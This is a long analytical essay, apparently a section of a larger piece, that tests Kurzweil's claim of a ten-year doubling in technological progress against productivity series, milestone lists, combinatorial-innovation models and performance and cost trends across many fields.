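A commenter in *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth being linear* summarises a statistical objection to Philippon's linear model. According to this objection, exponentials fit the longer trends better when the two models are compared fairly, and the straight line's advantage in recent data comes mostly from how Philippon modelled the random errors.

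Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, ran a more demanding test. They gave the exponential model a prior probability of 90 percent against the additive model, let the trend in both models change over time, and updated the odds according to how well each forecast productivity ten years ahead. The data up to 1960 were inconclusive, but by 2022 the probability of the additive model was close to 1. It stayed there when they changed the assumptions about errors and allowed sudden breaks in the trend. They could not reject a curve that bends upward more gently than an exponential. In the version published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, they describe US growth more cautiously as "conditionally additive".

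The shape of the trend also depends on the unit. Economists sometimes express the same productivity data as the efficiency of labour alone, which in Philippon's model means raising the figure to the power of about 1.4. This turns a straight line into an upward curve, but one far too shallow to fit a doubling every decade. In the first unit, the gain in 1983–2019 was the same as in 1947–1983, and in the second it was about 1.2 times as large. Exponential growth at the average US rate of 1.45 percent would have made the later gain 1.7 times the earlier one, and a doubling every decade would have made it 12 times.

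A better reply from a supporter of Kurzweil is that productivity may be a poor measure of technology. Total factor productivity growth is the part of output growth that economists can't attribute to the inputs they measure, so errors in measuring capital, hours or prices end up in it. Philippon's main series also includes gains from better education. When he removes education, the yearly gains appear to shrink slightly over time, though the trend is not statistically significant. Alexey Guzey and colleagues wrote that nobody should use total factor productivity to measure innovation.

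### More researchers for the same growth

Constant growth is less impressive given the effort it requires. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity has fallen across a wide range of industries. Wladawsky-Berger (2018) discusses their finding alongside Tyler Cowen's argument that the American economy has used up its low-hanging fruit, such as free land and the technologies of the Industrial Revolution.

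Their finding is about how much effort progress takes, so it does not determine an era ratio. If a technology grows by a constant percentage, its ratio depends on that percentage, however many people the growth requires. For the US economy, growth of 1.45 percent a year gives a half-century ratio of about 2. The number of researchers behind Moore's law increased 18-fold in a little over four decades, doubling every ten or eleven years. In this case research effort grew about as fast as Kurzweil said progress would, but it produced a steady percentage growth rate rather than a rising one.

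No research workforce can keep doubling at that pace, but the finding is compatible with fast progress in the past, since Moore's law was very fast. The finding also doesn't imply that ideas have run out. Faster, Please!'s *Why American growth falters despite abundant ideas* reports a Census Bureau study that found patents flourishing while growth faltered, which suggests that part of the problem arises after invention. The OECD's *Are ideas getting harder to find?* collects mixed evidence, including declining research efficiency in Japan and in drug development, and continued rapid innovation in computer systems.

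Guzey and colleagues, like Crawford, object to judging researchers by percentage growth. For Moore's law, they look instead at the number of transistors added. If the transistor count doubles every two years, the number added each year grows about a millionfold in forty years. Even with 18 times as many researchers, that is more than 50,000 times as many new transistors per researcher. Jones and colleagues nevertheless accept that straight-line productivity growth leaves the puzzle unsolved for the economy as a whole, because more researchers should produce larger yearly gains if ideas can be shared freely, yet those gains have hardly changed in the United States since the 1930s.

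## The view that progress is faster than exponential

Some researchers think technological progress is faster than exponential, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. They usually fit a hyperbola, a curve that would become infinite at a finite date, which they call a singularity. None of them expects an infinite number of inventions, so the dispute is about how well the curve describes the past and when it stops applying.

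### Why the test needs three periods

Suppose the level of technology, meaning all the change so far added up, follows

level = C / (tc − t)

where t is the year, tc is the date at which the curve becomes infinite, and C sets the scale. The level doubles whenever the time left halves. With tc = 2045, the year for which Kurzweil forecasts his own singularity, it doubles between 1845 and 1945, again by 1995 and again by 2020. Those doublings take 100, 50 and 25 years, and all the later ones fit into the 25 years that remain.

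The amount of change in a period is the level at its end minus the level at its start. The level is C/200 in 1845, C/150 in 1895, C/100 in 1945 and C/50 in 1995, so the three half-centuries bring C/600, C/300 and C/100. The era ratio is 2 for the first pair and 3 for the second. In general,

era ratio = time left at the start of the earlier period ÷ time left at the end of the later period

A single era ratio cannot reveal a hyperbola, because an exponential with a doubling time of 50 years also gives 2. But the exponential gives 2 every time, so a third period separates them. (Rising ratios could also come from double exponential growth, which never reaches infinity.)

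Many researchers fit the hyperbola to the rate of progress instead of the level. The amount of change in a period is then C ln(a/b), where a is the time left until the singularity at the start of the period and b is the time left at the end. Change accelerates less than it does when the level follows the hyperbola.

| Change, with 1845–1895 set to 1 | 1845–1895 | 1895–1945 | 1945–1995 | Era ratios |
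|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, doubling every 50 years | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2, 2 |
| Level follows C/(2045 − t) | 1 | 2 | 6 | 2, 3 |
| Rate follows C/(2045 − t) | 1 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 1.4, 1.7 |

Telling these patterns apart takes a long list. If the true pattern is 1, 2, 6, a tester needs about 1,350 entries to have an 80% chance of ruling out every steady exponential. If it is the milder pattern, the tester needs about 4,300.

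Huebner's 7,198 events are enough to test this view, and they count against it. On the bell curve he fitted to them, the nineteenth century has 2.0 times as many events as the eighteenth, and the twentieth has 1.8 times as many as the nineteenth. If the level of technology followed C/(2045 − t), those ratios would be 2.4 and 5.4. The fitted curve smooths out some detail, and the book that lists the events may have missed recent ones. Still, to hide a ratio of 5.4, the book would have to include twentieth-century events only a third as often as nineteenth-century ones. That is a large bias, but hiding a ten-year doubling would require a bias by a factor of more than 500, so the hyperbola is much harder to rule out.

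The list of famous patents is too short to reveal a slight bend, but it is long enough to rule out a hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2045. That curve would put 27, 52 and 147 of the 226 patents in the three successive half-centuries from 1840, whereas the actual counts are 80, 75 and 71.

### Forty thousand years of technology

Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev (2020) make the fullest historical case for a hyperbola in *A quantitative analysis of worldwide long-term technology growth*. They divide the last 40,000 years into four systems of production: hunting and gathering, crafts and farming, trade and industry, and a "scientific-cybernetic" system that began in the 1950s. Each system passes through six phases, from its first appearance in a few places to worldwide dominance and the early signs of a successor. They count the start of each phase as one technological shift, so the rate of progress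 is one divided by the length of the phase. The rate was 0.0001 shifts a year in the earliest phase, which lasted 10,000 years, and about 0.025 shifts a year in the phase from 1890 to 1929.

The rate follows C/(tc − t) with an R² of 0.99, where 1 would be a perfect fit, and the singularity, tc, falls in 2106. Because that date is so late, the curve is still fairly flat today. The rate had a doubling time of about 52 years in 2001, and the era ratios for the three half-centuries from 1845 are 1.3 and 1.4, both lower than the 1.6 of the slow-growth view. Growth can therefore be faster than exponential and still be far slower than Kurzweil says.

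The date of 2106 depends on phases that have not happened yet. Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev (2022), in *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity*, an expanded version of the paper, explain that a given phase takes up a similar share of each system. The opening phase, for example, always takes up about three-tenths. They use these shares to forecast the remaining phases up to 2090 and include the forecasts in their main calculation. When they use only the phases up to the present, the calculated date of the singularity is much earlier, roughly when Kurzweil and others expect it.

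The phases have not kept getting shorter, either. The phase from 1929 to 1955 lasted about 25 years, and the next lasted 40. Grinin and colleagues accept this because they expect the pace to fluctuate within each system. They think progress has slowed since the 1990s. They expect it to speed up in the 2030s, partly because ageing societies will drive advances in medicine, and to slow again late in the century. They interpret the singularity as the point where the acceleration ends.

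The high R² is weaker evidence than it looks, because the phases range in length from 10,000 years to 25 years, and any curve that makes prehistoric phases long and modern ones short will fit well. Only four phases begin between 1845 and 1995, which is far too few for the three-period test, and the authors dated all of them by judgement.

### Why combining inventions could produce a hyperbola

The economist Brian Arthur argued that new technologies are mostly combinations of existing ones. Solé, Amor and Valverde (2014), in *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation*, turned this idea into equations. N inventions form about N²/2 pairs, so doubling the number of inventions quadruples the number of pairs. If a fixed share of the pairs leads to something new each year, then

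dN/dt = μN²

where μ is a constant. The solution is N = 1/(μ(tc − t)), a hyperbola in the level. In Kurzweil's simpler model, knowledge grows in proportion to the existing stock, not to its square, which is why that model gives only exponential growth.

Solé and colleagues compared the model with US patents from 1835 to 2010. The last part of the series fits a hyperbola with a singularity in 2027. But during the industrial revolution, the rate of new patents was proportional to the total so far, which is exponential growth. From then until about 1990, the rate was proportional to the square root of the total, which is slower than exponential growth. They warn that it is hard to decide which years to fit, because changes at the patent office affect the numbers.

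Later patents contradict the fit. The US patent office issued patent number 8,000,000 in August 2011 and number 12,000,000 in June 2024, an increase of half. The fit implies that the total should have grown more than fourfold in that time. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) fits an ordinary exponential to the patent record from 1900 onwards.

The pair equation assumes that a very old invention is as likely to enter a new combination as a recent one. Solé and colleagues also let inventions age, measuring age by the number of inventions made since. If usefulness declines exponentially with age, the usable stock is

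usable stock = (1 − e^(−γN)) / γ

where γ is the speed of ageing. This can never exceed 1/γ. In their worked example γ is two in a million, so the usable stock levels off at the equivalent of 500,000 inventions, however many exist. The number of usable pairs then levels off too, and new inventions arrive at a constant rate. Growth that began as a hyperbola ends as a straight line, with an era ratio of 1.

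The curve may still become infinite if inventions age more slowly. Suppose their usefulness declines as a power of age, where γ is now that power, so that old inventions never quite drop out. If each combination uses k inventions, new inventions arrive in proportion to N^(k(1−γ)), and the curve becomes infinite only if k(1−γ) is greater than 1. For pairs, this requires γ to be below one half, and growth is exponential when γ is exactly one half. The argument therefore depends on how fast inventions drop out of use in new designs, as vacuum tubes mostly have and wheels and screws have not.

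Other models allow combinations of any size. Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019) give an example in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* in which the number of items starts at 10 and becomes infinite after about 242 units of time on average. By their formula, there are about 36 items halfway through that time and still only about 240 ten units before the end. This resembles the long, slow history of stone tools followed by the modern explosion of products. But such a curve looks unremarkable until shortly before it becomes infinite, so its slow early part is little help in predicting when that will happen.

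Bellina and colleagues trace the infinity to the assumption that time is continuous. If people make new combinations in steps, such as once a year, each year's total depends on the previous year's and is always finite. Growth can still be explosive, but it doesn't reach a singularity in any year.

Progress also depends on population, because people have to try out the combinations. Heylighen's *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* describes a model by Korotayev and others in which a larger population invents more, and better technology supports a larger population. Technology T grows as dT/dt = cPT, where P is population. If population quickly reaches the level that technology can support, then P = bT, and so dT/dt = bcT². This is the same as the pair equation, but the derivation doesn't require any assumption about combining.

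The model matches world population from 500 BC to 1962 very closely. Then families became smaller and the population grew more slowly than the model predicts. Heylighen suggests that the feedback may continue through healthier and better-educated people rather than more people, but admits that such "human potential" is hard to quantify. In *The gold-rush effect*, Bellina, Di Bona and colleagues (2026) also attribute acceleration to a growing number of explorers, drawn by earlier discoveries. In European patents and in scientific publications, they find that output per person is stable while total output grows exponentially.

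### What is linear in the Swedish data

Taalbi (2022), in *Long-run patterns in the discovery of the adjacent possible*, which a journal published in 2026, tested the combination idea on individual organisations. The data cover 3,086 innovations that 1,493 Swedish organisations launched between 1908 and 2016, according to edited articles in two engineering journals. Taalbi compared the number of innovations an organisation made in a year with the number it had made before:

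new innovations per year = constant × (innovations so far)^p

If organisations could exploit every pair of their past innovations, p would be 2. Taalbi's main estimate is 0.997, with a standard error of about 0.02.

The paper calls this result linear because the yearly rate of innovation rises in proportion to the accumulated stock. Kurzweil's simpler model makes the same assumption, which leads to exponential growth over time, not straight-line growth. The fitted constant means that an organisation adds about 1.9 percent to its stock each year. If that percentage stays the same, the stock doubles every 36 years and each half-century brings about 2.6 times as many innovations as the one before.

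However, the estimate does not show that the percentage stayed the same. The estimate remains 0.997 when Taalbi allows for differences between years, so it partly reflects how innovations are spread among organisations at a given time. If Sweden produced a fixed number of innovations every year, and each organisation's share was proportional to its past total, the estimate of p would still be 1, but the cumulative national total would rise in a straight line.

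The result is stronger evidence against unlimited combination inside firms. The number of possible combinations may grow explosively, but a firm can test only as many as its staff and money allow. Organisations with few past innovations have a p of about 1.5, so their innovation speeds up at first. If p stayed above 1, the leading firm would eventually make almost all innovations, and the Swedish data show no such concentration. Estimates of p based on averages are less precise, ranging from 0.65 to 1.02, but all are well below 2.

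Taalbi does not rule out faster growth in the economy as a whole, since the number of firms or inventors can increase, but expects limits on resources to make such growth temporary.

### Kurzweil's chart of milestones

Kurzweil's long-run evidence for acceleration is a chart of milestones in evolution and history, compiled from many authors' lists. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each milestone happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points lie close to a straight line with a slope of 1, so the gap after each milestone is roughly a fixed fraction of how long ago it happened. If that fraction were one half, a milestone 10,000 years ago would be followed by another 5,000 years later, and a milestone 100 years ago by another 50 years later.

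The rate of progress is one divided by the gap, so it doubled between 1,000 and 500 years before the present. That doubling took 500 years and ended 500 years ago. In general, a doubling that ended x years ago took x years, so a ten-year doubling occurred only once, between twenty and ten years ago.

If progress doubled every ten years and milestones were five years apart today, the gap a century ago would have been about 5,000 years. The plotted points would rise in a steep curve instead of a straight line.

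Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, calculated the curve for one version of the chart, which uses 27 milestones compiled by Modis. They run from the origin of the Milky Way to the internet and the human genome. The best fit is

rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

with an R² of 0.999. It gives about one major shift per century around 1829 and one per thousand years around AD 29. Kurzweil describes the trend as exponential, but Korotayev shows that an exponential fits these milestones badly.

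In 2001 this curve's doubling time was 14 years, close to Kurzweil's figure of ten, but in 1901 it was 64 years. The curve also doesn't support his comparisons between periods. On it, 1900–1920 has only 1.5 times as much change per year as the nineteenth century, but his claim requires more than 5 times. He also claims that the nineteenth century had more change than the nine centuries before it, and on the curve it has about a third as much. He could answer that later milestones matter more, but then the gaps between milestones would no longer measure the rate of progress.

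### A major invention every week

In 2005 the blogger Kevin Drum noticed that the chart in Kurzweil's new book stopped about thirty years before publication. He extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should be arriving about a week apart. The slope of the line implies that the gap between inventions is always a fixed fraction of the time before the present, so a month before the present the gap must be a fraction of a month. Drum, who otherwise agreed with Kurzweil about intelligent machines, asked what had happened to all these inventions.

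Kurzweil replied by email that it is not valid to extend a plot with two logarithmic axes. He intended the chart only to show that "a phenomenon has in fact accelerated in the past", and a logarithmic axis of time before the present cannot continue into the future. He wrote that a forecast needs an ordinary time axis, and pointed to his chart of how quickly people adopted the telephone, television and mobile phones. He added that exponential and double exponential trends reach "fantastic levels" but never a mathematical singularity.

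He is right about the future, but Drum had also extended the line through about 1975 to 2005, which had already passed, and the reply does not explain why the line failed there. The reply also means that the chart cannot test for a ten-year doubling, since any shortening of the gaps counts as acceleration. The adoption chart cannot test for it either, because it measures only how fast technologies spread.

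Even on an ordinary time axis, Modis's milestones do not show a doubling every decade. The last four gaps between milestones, starting from the Renaissance, are 314, 125, 50 and 45 years. If we measure between the midpoints of the gaps, the rate of milestones doubled in about 165 years at first and then in about 66. It hardly rose between the last two gaps. Three comparisons are not much evidence, but none gives a doubling time close to ten years.

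### How recency can draw the same line

A straight line with a slope of 1 can also appear when progress has not accelerated. Suppose important events happened at a constant rate, but the person listing them includes all of those from ten years ago, a tenth of those from a century ago and a hundredth of those from a thousand years ago. The gaps between listed events then grow in proportion to how long ago the events happened, which is the pattern on the chart.

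Modis's list looks much like this. It has about three entries for each tenfold step:

| Years before 2000 | Milestones |
|---|---|
| 100 to 1,000 | 3 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 3 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 3 |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 4 |
| 1 million to 10 million | 2 |
| 10 million to 100 million | 3 |
| 100 million to 1 billion | 3 |

Grouping several events into one milestone adds to the problem. A single milestone 1,440 years ago covers the fall of Rome, the Muslim conquests and the invention of zero and decimals, which someone compiling the list in the year 800 might have listed separately.

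Korotayev argues against dismissing the pattern as one author's habit. Alexander Panov, a Russian physicist, compiled his own list at about the same time as Modis. Neither knew of the other's work, and they used entirely different sources. Their lists differ a good deal, especially between 400 million and 150,000 years ago. Yet the curve that best fits Panov's list is almost the same as the one for Modis's, with a singularity in 2027 instead of 2029.

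This makes it unlikely that the pattern comes from Modis's choice of events. But both men were looking back from about the year 2000, so their agreement doesn't rule out a shared bias. The close fit over billions of years also doesn't help to date the singularity. For a milestone 4 billion years ago, end dates of 2029 and 2129 give practically the same rate, so the estimated date depends on the last few milestones.

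Korotayev interprets 2029 as a turning point after which progress will begin to slow, and he does not expect it to become many orders of magnitude faster around that date. The recency objection means that the straight line would appear whether or not progress had accelerated, but it does not prove that there was no acceleration before then. Few people would deny that more changed between 1000 and 2000 than in a typical thousand years of the Stone Age.

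Milestone lists compiled at different dates could distinguish between the two explanations. On the hyperbola that ends in 2029, milestones around 1900 should be about 60 years apart, whoever compiles the list. If recency produces the line, a list compiled in 1900 should show gaps that shrink towards zero as they approach 1900.

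## Whether change is counted in inventions or in performance

Timelines count inventions, whereas Kurzweil's computing charts measure performance. A field can produce the same number of inventions every decade while the performance of its machines grows exponentially. Both records can be accurate and still imply very different ratios of change between one era and the next.

### One machine measured several ways

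A machine that starts at one operation a second and doubles in speed every ten years performs 32 operations a second after fifty years and 1,024 after a century.

| Measure | First 50 years | Second 50 years | Era ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in operations per second | 31 | 992 | 32 |
| Percentage gain | 3,100% | 3,100% | 1 |
| Number of doublings | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Time saved on a job of 1,024 operations | 992 seconds | 31 seconds | 1/32 |

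With a ten-year doubling, the absolute gain is 32 times as large in the second half-century as in the first. The percentage gain and the number of doublings are the same in both. Someone who always runs the same job gets nearly all the benefit in the first half-century, because by the end of it the job takes only 32 seconds and little time is left to save.

Counting doublings is similar to counting inventions. If each important invention doubles performance, this machine adds five entries to a timeline in each half-century. Performance seems to rise in steps large enough to count. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) used 1.74 million product records to follow 29 properties of electronic components, such as the clock speed of memory chips. They recorded an advance whenever the leading products improved by more than about 26 percent between one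 year of data and the next. In 78 percent of cases the burst of advances lasted a single year, and on average the first year supplied 79 percent of the gain over three years. That share is high partly because each three-year window starts with an advance. Still, a steady growth rate for these components is an average of jumps and pauses.

The number of times a single machine's speed doubles per decade cannot itself keep doubling every decade for long. A machine whose speed doubled once in the first decade would have to double it twice in the second and 512 times in the tenth, making it about 10^308 times as fast after a century. Even in computing, the percentage growth rate was less than twice as high in the decades after 1980 as in 1945–1980, and it has since stopped rising. Anyone who defends the ten-year doubling therefore has to count absolute gains, or inventions across a growing range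 of fields.

### Which measure fits experience

The best argument for counting absolute gains is that people use them. When a town goes from one street lamp to 32, it lights a street or two, and going from 32 to 1,024 lights the rest. In *What Next?* (1999), the computer scientist Jim Gray pointed out that if storage and processing double every 18 months, the next 18 months add as much of both as all earlier history. Measured by the photographs and films that people keep on the new disks, this is a lot of change. But Gray also noted that the field's research literature was doubling only every five years.

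The best argument for counting doublings comes from the results people get with faster computers. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compared computing power with results in five areas and found that steady improvement required exponential growth in computing power. Each tenfold increase made three-day weather forecasts more accurate by a third of a degree and raised the score for predicting protein structures by 6.7 points out of 100. If computing power doubled every ten years, forecasts would improve by about half a degree every fifty years.

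Their chess result is weaker evidence, because the unit is already logarithmic. A tenfold increase in computing power accompanied a gain of 242 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one, so a gain of 242 points multiplies a program's odds against a fixed opponent by four. The programs' linear improvement in rating points is therefore an exponential improvement in odds.

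In oil exploration, a tenfold increase in computing power raised BP's drilling success rate by 43 percentage points, but the rate fell by 14 points a year if computing power stayed the same, because the easier wells were running out. By these figures, BP had to more than double its computing power every year to keep its success rate level.

Buyers also seem to care about percentage gains. Woo and Magee (2017), in *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion*, studied 18 products, including cars, washing machines and personal computers. Products spread faster if they were based on technologies with higher percentage growth in performance. The study does not show that buyers ignore absolute gains, because it could not have compared those across products measured in different units.

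For something people already do, such as checking the weather forecast, the number of doublings usually better measures the change they notice. Absolute gains are a better measure when people can use all the extra capacity, or when it makes something new possible, such as video on a phone. But a new use is an invention, so a timeline can count it, and most of the timelines give half-century ratios below 2.

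### How fast performance improves

Even when change is measured in absolute gains, the ratio depends heavily on the technology. Vaclav Smil argued in *Moore's Curse*, published in IEEE Spectrum, that microchips have given people unrealistic expectations of technology in general. The table converts some of his growth rates into doubling times and half-century ratios. The rates for motors, batteries and solar panels come from Triulzi and Magee's *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (2020).

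| Technology and measure | Growth per year | Doubling time | Half-century ratio of absolute gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam turbogenerators, efficiency | 1.5% | 47 years | 2.1 |
| US corn, yield | 2% | 35 years | 2.7 |
| New US cars, distance per gallon | 2.5% | 28 years | 3.4 |
| Indoor lighting, light per watt | 2.6% | 27 years | 3.6 |
| Electric motors, power per kilogram | 3.1% | 22 years | 4.7 |
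| Batteries, energy per kilogram | 7.0% | 10 years | 33 |
| Solar panels, watts per dollar | 9.5% | 7 years | 116 |
| Microchips, components per chip | 46% | 1.5 years | 11 billion |

The rates from motors downward are logarithmic, so a ten-year doubling would appear as 6.9 percent. The ratios assume that each rate lasts a century, although microchips have not existed that long and efficiencies cannot rise forever.

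Smil's rate for turbogenerators covers the twentieth century, and his rate for corn starts in 1950. He finds that the basic technologies of energy, materials and transport mostly improve by 1.5 to 3 percent a year, which gives ratios of 2.1 to 4.4 between successive 50-year periods. These ratios are somewhat higher than those from most timelines but far below the 32 implied by a doubling every decade.

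Corn yields may not be growing exponentially. Triulzi and Magee report that hybrid corn yields grew only 1.2 percent a year between 1996 and 2015. If yields had risen by the same number of bushels every year since 1950, averaging 2 percent growth, the rate in those later years would also have been about 1.2 percent. The two sources measure yields differently, so the match could be a coincidence. But if the gains are constant, as Philippon found for productivity, the era ratio for corn is 1.

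A fast trend can also stop. Ocean liners travelled at about 35 kilometres an hour in 1900, and the Boeing 707 flew at 885 in 1958. The speed of intercontinental travel therefore doubled about every 12 years, close to Kurzweil's figure for progress as a whole. Smil points out that this speed has hardly changed since.

### The spread across many fields

*Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2014) collected performance data for 28 technical fields and found that an exponential fitted all of them well. Triulzi and Magee list rates of improvement for these fields, from 3.1 percent a year for electric motors to 65 percent for optical telecommunications. In 24 of the fields, performance doubled in ten years or less. If progress means the absolute gain in performance, progress in those fields at least doubled from one decade to the next.

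These rates are hard to compare because they depend on how many qualities the measure combines. Benson and Magee (2015) explain in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data* that a measure should include the factors that influence buyers. For industrial 3D printers, the measure is speed times build volume, divided by layer thickness, machine size and cost. Performance on this measure grew by 38 percent a year, as it would if each of the five qualities improved by about 7.5 percent a year. The measure for electric motors includes only power and weight.

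The 28 fields also have long performance records, and they cover little more than 10 percent of US patents. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, estimated rates for 1,757 fields that cover 97 percent of patents. They relied on the finding that fields improve faster when their patents are more central in the citation network, and used 30 fields with measured rates to convert centrality into an improvement rate. More than 60 percent of the fields improve by less than 12.5 percent a year. The slowest include candles, handles and clothes hangers, at around 3 percent. The 20 fastest all involve software, and the highest estimate is 229 percent a year for network management, which is a doubling every four months.

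The curve that Singh and colleagues fitted to their estimates implies that performance doubles in under ten years in about three-quarters of fields. That share is probably too high. When Triulzi and Magee compared estimates from a close variant of the method with measured rates, the estimates were too high for all eight of the slowest fields. Individual estimates can also be far off. The estimate for electronic computation is 102 percent a year, while the measured rate is 33 percent.

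Costs show a similar spread. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) gathered cost records for 66 technologies and found no statistically significant improvement in 13. Only five became cheaper by more than 12 percent a year: DNA sequencing, hard disks, transistors, memory chips and laser diodes. The cost of DNA sequencing halved every ten months. Solar panels fell in price by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013, halving every five years on average, while coal cost about the same as in 1890 and nuclear electricity became more expensive. Farmer and Lafond chose technologies mainly because data were available, and many are industrial chemicals, so the sample is better evidence of how widely rates differ than of a typical rate.

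Where costs do fall, assuming a constant percentage decline per year gives a useful forecast. According to *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026), two simple rules did better than several alternatives in tests on about 60 technologies. One rule is that cost falls by a constant percentage each year. The other, Wright's law, is that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. The two rules give the same forecast as long as production grows exponentially.

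### Whether percentage growth has sped up

If each field improves at a constant percentage rate, the number of doublings can accelerate only if newer fields improve faster than older ones. John Lienhard, a professor of mechanical engineering, concluded that they do in *The Rate of Technological Improvement before and after the 1830s* (1979), which compared 14 technologies, from medieval clocks to integrated circuits. He left out improvements in size, such as taller buildings, because he doubted that engineers were strongly motivated to pursue size for its own sake.

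| Technology and measure | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical clocks, accuracy | 1400–1920 | 31 years |
| Steam power, efficiency | 1742–1850 | 23 years |
| Land transport, speed | 1803–1965 | 34 years |
| Air transport, speed | 1884–1967 | 9 years |
| Liquid-fuelled rockets, height | 1926–1957 | 3 years |
| Computers, speed of addition | 1945–1970 | 9 months |

Lienhard found that technologies from before the 1830s improved at similar rates, roughly doubling in performance over each thirty-year working life. After that, each new technology tended to improve faster than earlier ones, but established technologies kept their old pace. Land transport continued to double in speed about every 34 years, even after aircraft overtook it. He thought inventors and the public had come to expect faster improvement from new devices.

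His equation implies that the growth rate of the newest technologies has doubled every 25 years since 1832. The newest technologies therefore go through four times as many doublings in performance in each half-century as in the one before, an era ratio of 4. Change is thus accelerating even in the unit least favourable to Kurzweil, but a doubling every ten years would require a ratio of 32.

The evidence is thin, however, because only four of the 14 technologies began before 1832. The result also depends on the units. Lienhard measured cold by the inverse of absolute temperature, which rises without limit as the temperature approaches absolute zero. By that measure, progress from 1898 to 1933 was about 76 times as large as from 1860 to 1898. In degrees, it was less than a tenth as large, because experimenters had lowered the temperature by 213 degrees in the first period, which left only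 20 degrees between them and absolute zero.

The trend also failed for later technologies. By Lienhard's equation, performance should double every five months in a technology that began in 1980 and every four months in one that began in 1991. In Triulzi and Magee's data, performance doubled in about 18 months for magnetic resonance imaging, whose record starts in 1980, and in 22 months for industrial 3D printing, whose record starts in 1991. Among the more recent rates, only Singh and colleagues' estimates for some kinds of software come close to Lienhard's prediction.

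### Eight centuries of small arms

*Discovering a Regularity* (Kott, Perconti and Leslie, 2019) directly compares constant and rising percentage growth over a longer record, using more than 120 infantry weapons from medieval bows to assault rifles. It combines projectile speed, range, rate of fire and projectile mass into one score and fits five growth curves to it. One is a double exponential, taken from Kurzweil. Another is an exponential that switches to a faster rate in 1832, the date Lienhard proposed.

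The BIC in the table falls as the fit improves and rises with extra parameters, so a lower value is better. The forecast errors come from tests that used only data available in 1800 or 1900.

| Curve | R² | BIC | Average forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.942 | −303 | 13.3% |
| Growth rate rises in a straight line | 0.955 | −326 | 11.2% |
| Growth rate rises with the square of time | 0.950 | −315 | 17.9% |
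| Double exponential | 0.955 | −318 | 11.4% |
| Exponential with a break in 1832 | 0.961 | −334 | 15.3% |

The exponential with a break fits best, and the curve whose growth rate rises in a straight line forecasts best. Kott and colleagues preferred the second curve overall, partly because it is simpler. The double exponential is best on none of the three measures, though it comes close on forecasting. The plain exponential fits worst.

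The percentage growth rate of small-arms performance therefore seems to have risen slowly. On the curve that Kott and colleagues chose, the score was doubling only about every 23 years in 2000. The second half of the twentieth century brought 4.5 times as much absolute gain as the first, but only 1.07 times as many doublings.

The score complicates the comparison because Kott and colleagues chose the weight of each property to make the score follow the curve they were testing. Each curve therefore has its own definition of a better weapon. Rate of fire has almost no weight under the exponential curve but considerable weight under the others. On the preferred score, a modern M27 assault rifle is about 38,000 times as good as a longbow from 1180, while its range is about seven times as long. The 38,000 figure has no obvious meaning for a soldier, and neither do the absolute gains in the score.

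### From one field to technology as a whole

A trend in chips, gene sequencing or artificial intelligence describes only that field, and others may improve more slowly for physical reasons. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, attribute differences in the rate of improvement to how strongly performance responds to a change in a design parameter, such as size, and to how many other parts an engineer has to adjust when changing one. Chips process information and need little power, so engineers can divide them into fairly independent parts. In an engine or a power system, the parts have to match one another and get rid of waste heat, so improving one often causes problems in others.

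Adding up absolute performance across fields would hide these differences, because the fastest field would soon make up almost all of the total. Suppose two fields each start with a score of 1, and one doubles every two years while the other doubles every 35. After fifty years the first scores about 34 million and the second 2.7. The second field then has almost no effect on the total, even if people spend most of their money on it.

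Economists avoid this by weighting each field's percentage growth by its share of spending. Suppose computing receives 3 percent of spending and improves by 30 percent a year, while everything else improves by 1.5 percent. The weighted average is

0.03 × 30% + 0.97 × 1.5% = 2.4%

Overall performance then doubles every 29 years, and the half-century ratio is 3.2. Computing supplies 38 percent of the growth despite its small share of spending. This is consistent with an estimate cited by Thompson and colleagues that information technology has contributed more than a third of productivity improvement since 1974. An unweighted average of the two growth rates would be almost 16 percent, a doubling every four and a half years.

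If both growth rates stayed the same, computing would need to make up about 19 percent of spending for the weighted average to double every ten years. Its share could rise if people bought much more computing as it became cheaper, but it would fall if they bought only a little more and spent the savings on housing or health care. A technology can therefore keep improving quickly for decades while its effect on the average shrinks.

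Weighting by spending has its own bias, because people may pay little or nothing for something they value highly, such as a search engine or a phone map. To produce a ten-year doubling in this example, the value that spending leaves out would have to add about 4.5 percentage points of growth every year, nearly twice the growth already in the weighted average.

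## The forecast for the first quarter of this century

Most of the lists of innovations end before 2001, when Kurzweil's ten-year figure starts to apply, or soon after. But in his Edge interview, dated 24 March 2001, Kurzweil also forecast that the next 25 years would bring four times the progress of the whole twentieth century. Those 25 years ended in March 2026.

If the rate of progress doubles smoothly every ten years, the first quarter of this century brings about 4.7 times as much progress as the whole twentieth century, slightly more than he forecast. The average year since 2001 would then have brought almost 19 times as much change as the average year of the twentieth century. The multiple is smaller if doubling was slower in the early decades of the twentieth century. In the same interview, he estimated that the twentieth century's progress equaled 25 years at the current rate. On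 that estimate, smooth doubling from 2001 gives 2.7 times the twentieth century's progress.

| Assumption about progress | Change in 25 years, as a multiple of the 20th century's |
|---|---|
| Rate doubles every 10 years | 4.7 |
| Level follows a hyperbola that ends in 2045 | 1.8 |
| Rate doubles every 35 years | 0.74 |
| Rate grows 1.05% a year, as in the merged innovation lists | 0.46 |
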